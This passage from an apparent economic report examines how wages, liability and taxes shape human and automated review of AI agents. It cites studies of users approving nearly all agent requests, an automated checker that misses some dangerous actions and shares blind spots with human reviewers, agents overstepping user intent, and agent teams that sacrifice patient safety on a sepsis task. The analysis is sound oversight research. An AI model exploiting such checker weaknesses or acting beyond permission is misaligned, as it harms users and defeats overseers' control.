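| Situation | Tasks AI does more cheaply than people | Tasks the firm can afford to check | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Computing power doubles | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Computing power doubles and wages rise 20% | 72 | 33 | 39 |
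| Computing power doubles and experts lose a quarter of their experience | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing power doubles and the checking budget rises by half | 60 | 60 | 0 |

As in the earlier cost comparison, higher wages encourage firms to use agents and discourage them from checking the agents' work. A firm may use agents even for tasks it doesn't check, because it keeps the savings and bears only part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues call the damage that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, since the work looks sound until its defects appear. Greater liability would make firms spend more on checking. Firms also have reason to spend too little on developing better checking methods, because their competitors benefit from those methods without paying for them.

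Experience may also decline as agents take over the work that junior staff learn from. In the model, an expert's long-run experience is proportional to the time spent on practical work and simulated practice. If junior staff spend 30 hours a week on practical work and two on simulations, and agents take over half of the practical work, experience eventually falls by 47% unless the firm adds more simulated practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have hired relatively few young people for jobs exposed to AI. This is consistent with agents taking over the work junior staff learn from, but it does not show that the next generation of reviewers will be worse at catching mistakes.

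Much of the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. Agents can eventually do every task because nothing in the model limits the growth of computing power. Reviewers gain experience only through practice, and the model assumes that people do less practical work as agents improve. Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They do not use data to establish how quickly either cost is changing, so other evidence is needed to show whether the model's conditions for oversight falling behind are met. They also describe ways to close the gap, including monitoring tools that reveal mistakes sooner, and note that some work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce.

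### What users approve and when they interrupt

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by Claude), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

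Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Another Anthropic study, of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives this some support. Users whom a classifier rated as experts in the task set off about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. About 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as a passing test, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise. People who understand the work may be able to delegate more of it safely.

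The same figures could also reflect declining care. A user who has turned off approvals can interrupt only while watching, and may be too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, on which people generally interrupt more often.

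Another weakness of the comparison is that someone who completes 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is not a typical user. To tell careful supervision from neglect, researchers would need to know how many serious errors occurred in automatically approved sessions and how many the interruptions prevented.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

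Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. They may pay more attention to plans, or find more in them to disagree with. The 97% approval rate for actions leaves out those that users had already decided not to review, so the share of actions that nobody examines is larger than that rate suggests. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to allow certain commands, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to permit nearly any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

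### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

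If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, each error caught costs about seven times as much as it would with a perfect reviewer. If they catch 5%, it costs 20 times as much. A firm that knew these rates would often have reason to abandon human review.

People may do better when the consequences are real. The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving the command caused no damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check. But the decline within a session looks more like habit or fatigue than a lack of personal stake, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

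In a smaller experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident in their judgement. They missed them because they ran general checks that could not reveal the problem, or misread the evidence when they did find it.

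This gives some support to the idea that better agents can be harder to supervise. If an agent tests its code and fixes every visible failure before handing it over, the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that cause no visible failure. The agent makes fewer mistakes, but people catch a smaller proportion of them. People can also become less attentive when an agent succeeds repeatedly. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment, and one described examining a system's work at first, then checking less once it seemed to be doing well.

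An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that chose between them on accuracy and price could have to review about a third more work.

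Testing an agent before deployment helps, but it cannot replace review during use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might act, and that thoroughly testing long sequences of actions costs too much for most firms.

These experiments measure how well people review, but not whether they are getting worse at it. They also concern programming, where a reviewer can run the code, while someone checking an insurance denial may have no equivalent test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of fairly artificial checking tasks, so much less is known about how reviewers perform at work.

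### When several agents share the work

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and something similar can happen when a firm divides a job among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on the same programming tasks. Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same Claude model.

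In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

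The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, will behave as well in a team on another task.

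To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was harming patients, or try to fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, the behaviours were also common in teams but explained less of the gap.

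Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, often helped, but results varied between models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

The study used artificial conflicts between two goals and covered only Claude models. It measured agents' failure to oversee one another, not failures by human reviewers. The results still matter for a firm's cost comparison, because a firm that estimates *h*, the expected harm of an unreviewed action, from tests of a single agent may underestimate the harm a team of agents would do. Appointing an agent as safety lead takes almost no staff time and, where it works, can reduce *h* without the expense of more human review.

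### Evidence that firms still hold agents back

Most uses of agents appear to be low-risk. When Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or almost 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements from single actions, without seeing the rest of the customer's system, so the figures could be too high or too low. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

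People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Catalini and colleagues' model would predict this, since complex work is harder to verify. Anthropic suggests two other reasons: approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Many deployed agents run only briefly before a person steps in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These limits reduce the amount of unchecked work, provided the person reviews what the agent has done and doesn't just approve it.

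Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes, and the median was around 45 seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, since METR measured how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measured how long Claude ran. A firm would also be right to closely supervise work that fails half the time, so the gap is weak evidence that firms are too cautious.

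According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements can be true, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people remain involved in most changes. But the 88% figure measures human involvement better than oversight, because "steer or contribute" could describe an engineer who reads every line or one who only writes the original request.

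Some firms have also reversed decisions to replace staff, at least in part. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

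Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank apologised, said the jobs were not redundant and let the affected staff keep them.

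Both cases involved customer service bots with limited scope to act, and both companies had good reason to notice the problem. Klarna risked losing dissatisfied customers, while Commonwealth Bank faced a backlog of calls and a union dispute. An insurer whose agent wrongly refuses claims may see lower costs and few complaints. Reversals show that firms can correct delegation that hurts them, but they are little evidence that firms will do so when the harm falls mainly on other people.

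### Using AI to check AI

A firm that finds human review too slow or unreliable can have another AI do the review. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the firm uses whichever kind of review is cheaper, and AI review gets cheaper as computing power grows. If the firm switched to AI review, its review costs would depend on the price of computing instead of wages.

In the original clothes shop, a clerk's check costs $1 and the expected harm of an unreviewed refund is 30 cents, so the shop leaves 78% of refunds unchecked even though it bears all the harm. If an AI could do the same check for 2 cents and catch every error, the shop would check every refund as long as it bore at least 7% of the harm. Cheap, accurate AI review would therefore bring about much of the checking that would otherwise require strong liability, and a rise in clerks' pay would no longer weaken supervision.

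In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

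An earlier test on real mistakes gave a weaker result. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

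Wages can still matter when AI does the checking, because someone may have to deal with its false alarms. Anthropic's check begins with a fast filter that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, slower stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In auto mode, Claude usually responds to a block by looking for a safer approach, so most false alarms take up nobody's time. If a firm instead sent every alarm to a clerk who earned $30 an hour and took a minute to resolve each one, the false alarms from 10,000 harmless actions would cost $425 with the first stage alone and $20 with both. A higher wage would give the firm more reason to use the second stage, even though it lets more dangerous actions through.

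A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second check makes the firm more confident without catching anything more.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether checkers miss the same commands, although it compares people with an AI rather than one AI with another. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of those 116, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Some commands may be hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, in which case adding checkers of any kind would help less than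 their separate scores suggest.

Two AI models from the same developer might have even more in common. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, review by agents running on the same model did not reliably make the team safer. Developers can try to make the checker's mistakes differ from the agent's. Anthropic shows the model that checks Claude's actions only those actions and the user's messages. It hides Claude's explanations, so that Claude cannot persuade the checker that a dangerous action is safe, and the results of web searches and other tools, which might contain instructions from an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, the checker performed better with this shorter record than with the full one. But giving the checker different information does not remove blind spots that come from similar training.

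Catalini and colleagues treat shared blind spots as a serious danger. In their model, agents drift away from what people want in proportion to the gap between what AI can do and what people can check, and using AI to check AI multiplies the rate of drift by a number much larger than one. They assume this number rather than measure it. The formula would also give no drift if cheap AI checks closed the gap completely, however large the multiplier. Their warning therefore depends on measuring the gap by what people can check, not by what the firm believes it has checked.

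### Whether wages, liability or compliance costs are the cause

As of December 2026, no known study shows that wages, liability or compliance costs have made human oversight of AI agents fall behind delegation. Good evidence shows that people approve nearly everything coding agents ask to do, and some evidence suggests that they miss most dangerous requests. Neither finding shows whether this happens because review is expensive.

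In Anthropic's experiment, testers became much worse at catching dangerous commands as a session went on, although their pay and liability didn't change. Wages could matter indirectly, since a firm that pays reviewers less could more easily afford to give them shorter shifts. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter shifts alone would not have made their review reliable.

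Liability is also an incomplete explanation. A programmer who lets an agent delete the wrong files often suffers the consequences, or at least has to explain them to an employer. Yet programmers approve 97% of requests. If many of these approvals are careless, people can neglect review even when they bear much of the harm. Raising the firm's share, *s*, may then do less than the formula for *a*\* predicts, unless the firm also changes how its staff review.

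The evidence says even less about compliance costs, because most of it comes from programming, which laws on automated decisions seldom cover.

Product design can change oversight much faster than any of these costs can. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so an AI began approving actions for many users who had previously approved them themselves. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the computing used for these checks. The switch required no change in wages or law, but costs may still have influenced Anthropic's decision. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and the product appeals partly because it saves expensive programmers' time.

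The model's predictions can be tested. If reviewers' pay matters, firms with better-paid programmers should have given up manual approval sooner, even after accounting for the difficulty of the programmers' work. If liability matters, firms should have kept manual approval longer where a mistake could lead to a large claim from a customer. Anthropic initially left the choice to its enterprise customers, so its records of which firms switched, and when, could help test both predictions. To establish that oversight had fallen behind, researchers would also need to know how many serious errors got through before and after each firm switched.

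## Taxes and subsidies that change the price of delegation

Taxes affect the decision to delegate even where no law mentions AI, because the costs of workers, machines and agents all include tax. In the United States, labour is taxed much more heavily than capital.

### How the United States taxes workers and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the effective tax rate on labour was about 25.5% in the 2010s. This is the gap between what an employer pays for a worker and what the worker gains from the job. Most of it is payroll and income tax. The rest arises because workers value benefits such as health insurance at less than the benefits cost. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare payments that people lose when they find work.

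The effective tax rate on equipment and software, which is the share of an investment's return paid in tax, fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A major cause was a series of laws that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

Suppose a company that pays tax at 21% buys a $1,000 machine. If it can deduct the whole price at once, it saves $210 in tax that year. The government has in effect paid for 21% of the machine and will later take 21% of what the machine earns, so the tax hardly discourages the purchase. If the company must spread the deduction over ten years, it still saves $210 in total, but the saving is worth less because most of it comes later.

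The 2017 reform allowed full write-offs only until 2022, after which the allowance shrank each year. According to Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, the 2025 tax package again lets firms immediately deduct spending on equipment, research and development, and manufacturing buildings. No known study has recalculated the effective rates since then, but 5% is probably a better guide to the present system than 10%.

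Michel denies that immediate deduction is a subsidy, and he is right that it now matches the deduction for wages, which firms take in the year they pay them. But Acemoglu and colleagues compare more than these two deductions. An employer owes payroll tax on a clerk's wages and nothing equivalent on a machine. A company that borrows to buy the machine can also deduct the interest, which by their formula can turn the tax on the investment into a small subsidy. Michel attributes the low tax rate they calculate for capital largely to a failure to account properly for timing, but they do discount each deduction according to when the firm receives it.

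Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Replacing the rates of the 2010s with these would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4%. If those rates were politically impossible, they would add a 10.15% tax on automation, so that firms automated a task only when this cut its cost by more than that percentage. This would raise employment by 1.14%. The tax does little economic harm because it stops only the automation that saves firms least.

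The estimates come from a model of the whole economy as it was before AI agents, and they depend on uncertain assumptions about how tax affects work and saving. A 10% tax would do little to stop the most profitable uses of agents. In the original clothes shop example, the agent cuts the cost of a refund from $2.70 to 93 cents.

### AI bought as a service

A shop that rents an agent by the task has no machine to write off. It deducts the fee in the year it pays it, as it does with wages. Generous write-off rules for equipment therefore help the shop only if the provider passes on its own tax savings.

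The companies that own the servers save a great deal in tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that many states exempt data centres from sales or property taxes. These breaks cover all of the companies' business, not only AI. Ramzanali writes that the specialist developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not yet profitable. It is unclear how much of any saving reaches customers, but it must be small compared with the thousandfold fall in the price of a model as capable as GPT-4.

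For a rented agent, the payroll tax is therefore the more important part of the tax gap. A clerk's pay comes to $2.50 per refund, and the employer's half of the US payroll tax adds about 19 cents to that, nearly as much as the agent costs to run.

Taxes on services can instead raise the price of delegation. A British bank generally cannot reclaim the 20% value-added tax on an AI service it buys. It pays no VAT on its employees' wages but does pay employer National Insurance at 15%, so the net effect depends on how much it would spend on the service and on wages.

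The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *Future tax policy*, distinguish between AI that consumers use directly and AI that firms use to produce something else. They favour taxing the final service instead of the investment behind it. On that principle, it is reasonable to tax a chatbot subscription for home use, but taxing the shop's refund agent, a business input, would distort how the shop produces its service. Their argument is about raising revenue efficiently, so a tax on a business input may still be justified if the input harms other people.

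### What each tax or subsidy does to review

Suppose the clothes shop uses its agent for the riskier refunds. Each unchecked refund causes an expected 50 cents of harm, of which the shop bears 30 cents and customers bear 20. As before, a check costs $1, the agent costs 20 cents to run, and mistakes spread at the same rate (*β* = 1.5). The shop leaves 78% of refunds unchecked. If it also counted its customers' losses, it would leave only 33% unchecked.

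The table shows how the shop would respond to different taxes and subsidies. The last column includes customers' losses but leaves out taxes and subsidies, since these only move money between the shop and the government.

| Policy | Unreviewed share | Shop's cost per refund | Customers' loss per refund | Total cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | $0.93 | $0.34 | $1.26 |
| 20-cent tax on every agent refund | 78% | $1.13 | $0.34 | $1.26 |
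| 10% payroll tax on clerks | 89% | $0.94 | $0.41 | $1.35 |
| 20-cent subsidy for each check | 56% | $0.86 | $0.20 | $1.15 |
| 20-cent charge on each unreviewed refund | 56% | $1.06 | $0.20 | $1.15 |
| 40-cent charge on each unreviewed refund | 33% | $1.15 | $0.10 | $1.12 |

The flat tax raises money but, as expected from the cost comparison, doesn't change how the shop supervises its agent. With clerks costing $2.70 per refund, the shop would give up the agent only if the tax exceeded $1.77. A tax that high would end a use that saves more than it costs customers, even with the shop's poor supervision.

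The payroll tax makes the agent more attractive and checking more expensive. Cutting the tax does the opposite. Acemoglu and colleagues argue for lower labour taxes, and this is an additional advantage that their model doesn't include. If a tax cut reduced the cost of clerks by 10%, the unreviewed share would fall from 78% to 67%.

The subsidy and the 20-cent charge have the same effect on checking, since each makes a checked refund 20 cents cheaper relative to an unchecked one. But the shop's cost per refund is 20 cents lower with the subsidy than with the charge, so the subsidy would also lead some undecided firms to start using agents, possibly with many actions still unreviewed. A government could combine a 27-cent charge with a 13-cent subsidy, which would bring the unreviewed share down to 33%, and the charges would roughly pay for the subsidies.

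The best charge here is 40 cents because, at an unreviewed share of 33%, that is what one more unchecked refund costs customers. A regulator would not know the exact figure, but it wouldn't need to. If it set the charge at 70 cents, the shop would check every refund, at a total cost of $1.20 per refund. That is too much checking, but it is still cheaper than having no charge.

Measuring review is harder than setting the rate. As with legal duties of review, the shop could avoid a 20-cent charge by having a clerk click "approve" for 8 cents. A flat 20-cent subsidy would be worse, because the shop would make a profit of 12 cents on every click. The government could reduce this problem by paying 20% of reviewers' wages, so that the shop would receive less than 2 cents for the same click. Either policy would need approval logs that show how long each check took, and a definition of which actions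 are risky enough to count.

Subsidising better tools avoids some of these difficulties. If a tool halved the time for a proper check, the unreviewed share would fall to 22% with no charge or subsidy on individual refunds. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms tend to spend too little on better checking methods, which supports using public money here. Tools may also become more useful relative to staff as agents improve, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon which finds that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI becomes more reliable.

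Unlike a tax on actions, a tax on tokens also applies to review. If the shop has a second AI check each refund, it would owe tax on the checker's tokens too. It would also owe more if its agent tested its own work. At the low rates in most proposals the difference hardly matters, but a heavy token tax would discourage a cheap form of review.

### The argument that firms destroy their own customers' demand

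Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a reason to tax automation even if AI never makes a mistake. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces them, they spend less. The firm keeps all the saving, but most of the lost spending would have gone to its competitors.

In an example sector of seven firms, each job pays $100 and AI can do the work for $30. These figures follow the values in the paper's charts. A firm that replaces a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income, for example through another job, and would have spent half of the $70 not recovered on the sector's products. Demand therefore falls by $35, but that firm loses only a seventh of this, or $5.

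Fitting AI into the business also has a cost, which rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, so it automates 65% of its jobs. If the firms acted together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Each firm would then earn about $6.10 more per job than with no automation, compared with about $1.60 more at 65%.

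Firms automate too much even though they can all foresee the damage, because a firm that held back would still lose sales when its competitors cut jobs and would also give up its own savings. The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows, because each one bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopoly would bear all of it, so it would automate the right amount.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test other remedies by asking whether they change the gain from automating one more job. A tax on profits doesn't, since the level of automation that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Neither does a universal basic income, which adds the same amount to spending however many jobs firms automate. Giving workers shares in their employer helps a little, but in the example, even handing over all the profits would reduce automation only from 65% to about 61%. If four of the seven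 firms agreed to cooperate, they would automate 50% of their jobs, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. Retraining works better because it helps displaced workers recover lost income, but it closes the gap only if they recover all of it.

Their preferred solution is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. The tax would be $30 for each automated job, which matches the sales that the firm's competitors lose. It would bring automation down to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. Like the flat tax on refunds, it would not change how much of an agent's work a firm checks.

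The result depends heavily on where the money spent on automation goes. In the example, the last job that each firm automates costs $95 to automate, $30 for the AI and $65 for integrating it, compared with a wage of $100. The model treats that $95 as leaving the sector. If the people who received it spent half of it there, as workers do, automating the job would add $47.50 to demand and remove only $35. Some of the money might go abroad or to wealthy owners who spend little, and some of the integration cost may be disruption rather than a payment to anyone. But a model that leaves out all spending by AI developers and their staff overstates the loss. The paper does test the effect of the automating firms' owners spending part of their profits, and finds that this narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

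The basic model also keeps output fixed, so prices fall when people spend less. It includes firms' lost revenue but not customers' benefit from lower prices. It also leaves out a central bank, which might cut interest rates when demand weakens. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's theory predicts falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but they say displacement has not yet reached the scale or speed needed for this to happen. Aldasoro and colleagues found that European firms adopted AI without cutting staff in the short run. Both points are reasons to wait for more evidence before imposing a $30 tax on a $100 job.

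### Income, inequality and lost learning

Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2022) focuses more on how quickly a technology arrives. When it arrives suddenly, workers lose income before they can change occupation, and many cannot borrow enough to cover the loss. The government can give them time to adjust by taxing the technology at first and then phasing out the tax. The argument applies to AI agents if firms can adopt them much faster than workers can retrain, but the paper's application to automation covers routine jobs and earlier technology.

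*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) examines how a government should treat a technology that makes some people richer and others poorer. If the government could compensate the losers perfectly through other taxes, it would have no reason to tax the technology. Because it cannot, a tax can be worthwhile, but Costinot and Werning estimate a low rate for robots, roughly 1% to 3.7%. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The $30 tax in the demand example is much higher, at 100% of the AI's price.

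*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, models how automation affects what junior staff learn. Workers in the model gain skill by doing entry-level tasks and later become managers, who create new tasks using the same technology. A firm that automates junior work ignores the loss of skill because many of the workers it would have trained would later have left for other firms.

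When on-the-job learning is important enough, an economy can settle into either of two patterns. In one, junior staff learn a lot, and cheaper technology helps skilled managers create more work for the next generation to learn from. In the other, cheaper technology removes junior tasks until learning stops. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so workers bear almost all of the loss if the economy settles into the second.

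A tax on all use of the technology could backfire here, because it would also discourage managers from creating new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues combine a tax on the profits from automating tasks with a subsidy at the same rate for spending on new ones. In practice, a tax authority would struggle to separate automation from the creation of new tasks when a firm pays for both through a single AI subscription.

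All of these arguments would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake, because they concern people's income, spending or skills. A tax designed around them may do nothing to prevent a mistake such as wrongly cancelling an insurance policy. The learning argument comes closest to addressing mistakes, since reviewers need experience, but the model doesn't include accidents.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study new algorithms that may harm people outside the transaction, when nobody knows in advance how much damage they will do. In their model, neither official approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome. If testing is cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability for developers comes close, even when developers cannot afford to pay for all the damage. Their earlier work on taxing robots was about workers. According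 to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, it found that the best robot tax declines to zero as displaced workers retire and new workers choose their occupations knowing about automation.

A charge on unreviewed high-risk actions could supplement liability where victims seldom claim compensation, because the firm would pay before anyone had to notice or prove the harm. But unlike a test, the charge would not show how dangerous the agent is.

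### Proposals for taxing AI

The most developed American proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. A new federal agency would use the money to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

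The sponsors say the tax would also save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage of automating them (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). At the starting rates, the effect would be tiny. If the clothes shop's provider passed on the whole 3%, the agent would cost 0.6 cents more per refund, compared with the 19 cents of payroll tax on a clerk. The bill is better understood as a way to pay for jobs than to slow delegation.

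Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*). Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for data centres and adding an excise tax. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. The Sanders tax would affect who owns the companies but would not directly change what a firm pays to run or check an agent.

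Support also comes from people in the technology industry. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, is willing to have the company pay a 10% token tax. The economist Simon Johnson has described a tax on computing as a sensible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes. Ramzanali lists several taxes that employers would pay instead, including a tax on layoffs that would work much like severance pay.

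These proposals have several aims, and Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes should achieve. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxing labour, so a government may want to tax AI to replace lost revenue. A broad tax with a low rate suits that purpose. A tax meant to prevent accidents should be narrow and let firms avoid it by checking risky actions, so it would raise less money the better it worked.

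### Objections and replies

Critics of token taxes doubt that anyone can define what to tax. A token has no standard size, so a company that owed a fixed amount per token could reduce its bill by making each token longer. A fixed tax also becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens is 10% when they cost $1, but 100% when they cost 10 cents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports both objections, but its own reason for rejecting token taxes is that the number of tokens does not track the value that AI creates.

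*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes taxing a percentage of the customer's bill, which would avoid most of this problem. A provider that redefined its tokens but charged the same total would owe the same tax. Companies could still hide AI in a larger software subscription, or use their own models without billing anyone. The Casar bill includes some transactions between affiliated companies to cover the second case.

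Kelly's bill shows how a definition can go wrong. It taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, according to Leahey (2026). If file size determined the tax, a two-megabyte photograph of a torn coat would count as 200 units, while the instruction to pay the refund, which is the part that can cost somebody money, would fit into one.

Firms might also move taxable activity abroad. *Position* proposes that cloud companies collect the tax in the country where customers use the tokens, regardless of where the servers are. This would stop a shop from avoiding the tax by choosing a foreign provider, but a multinational could still move its whole refund department to another country, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest agreements between countries or charges at the border.

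A firm can download an open-weight model and run it itself, so there is no provider's fee to tax. Under the Casar bill, a company that deployed such a model to reduce workforce costs would pay the tax. This could be hard to enforce, because many firms reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, and they can give reasons other than AI for doing so.

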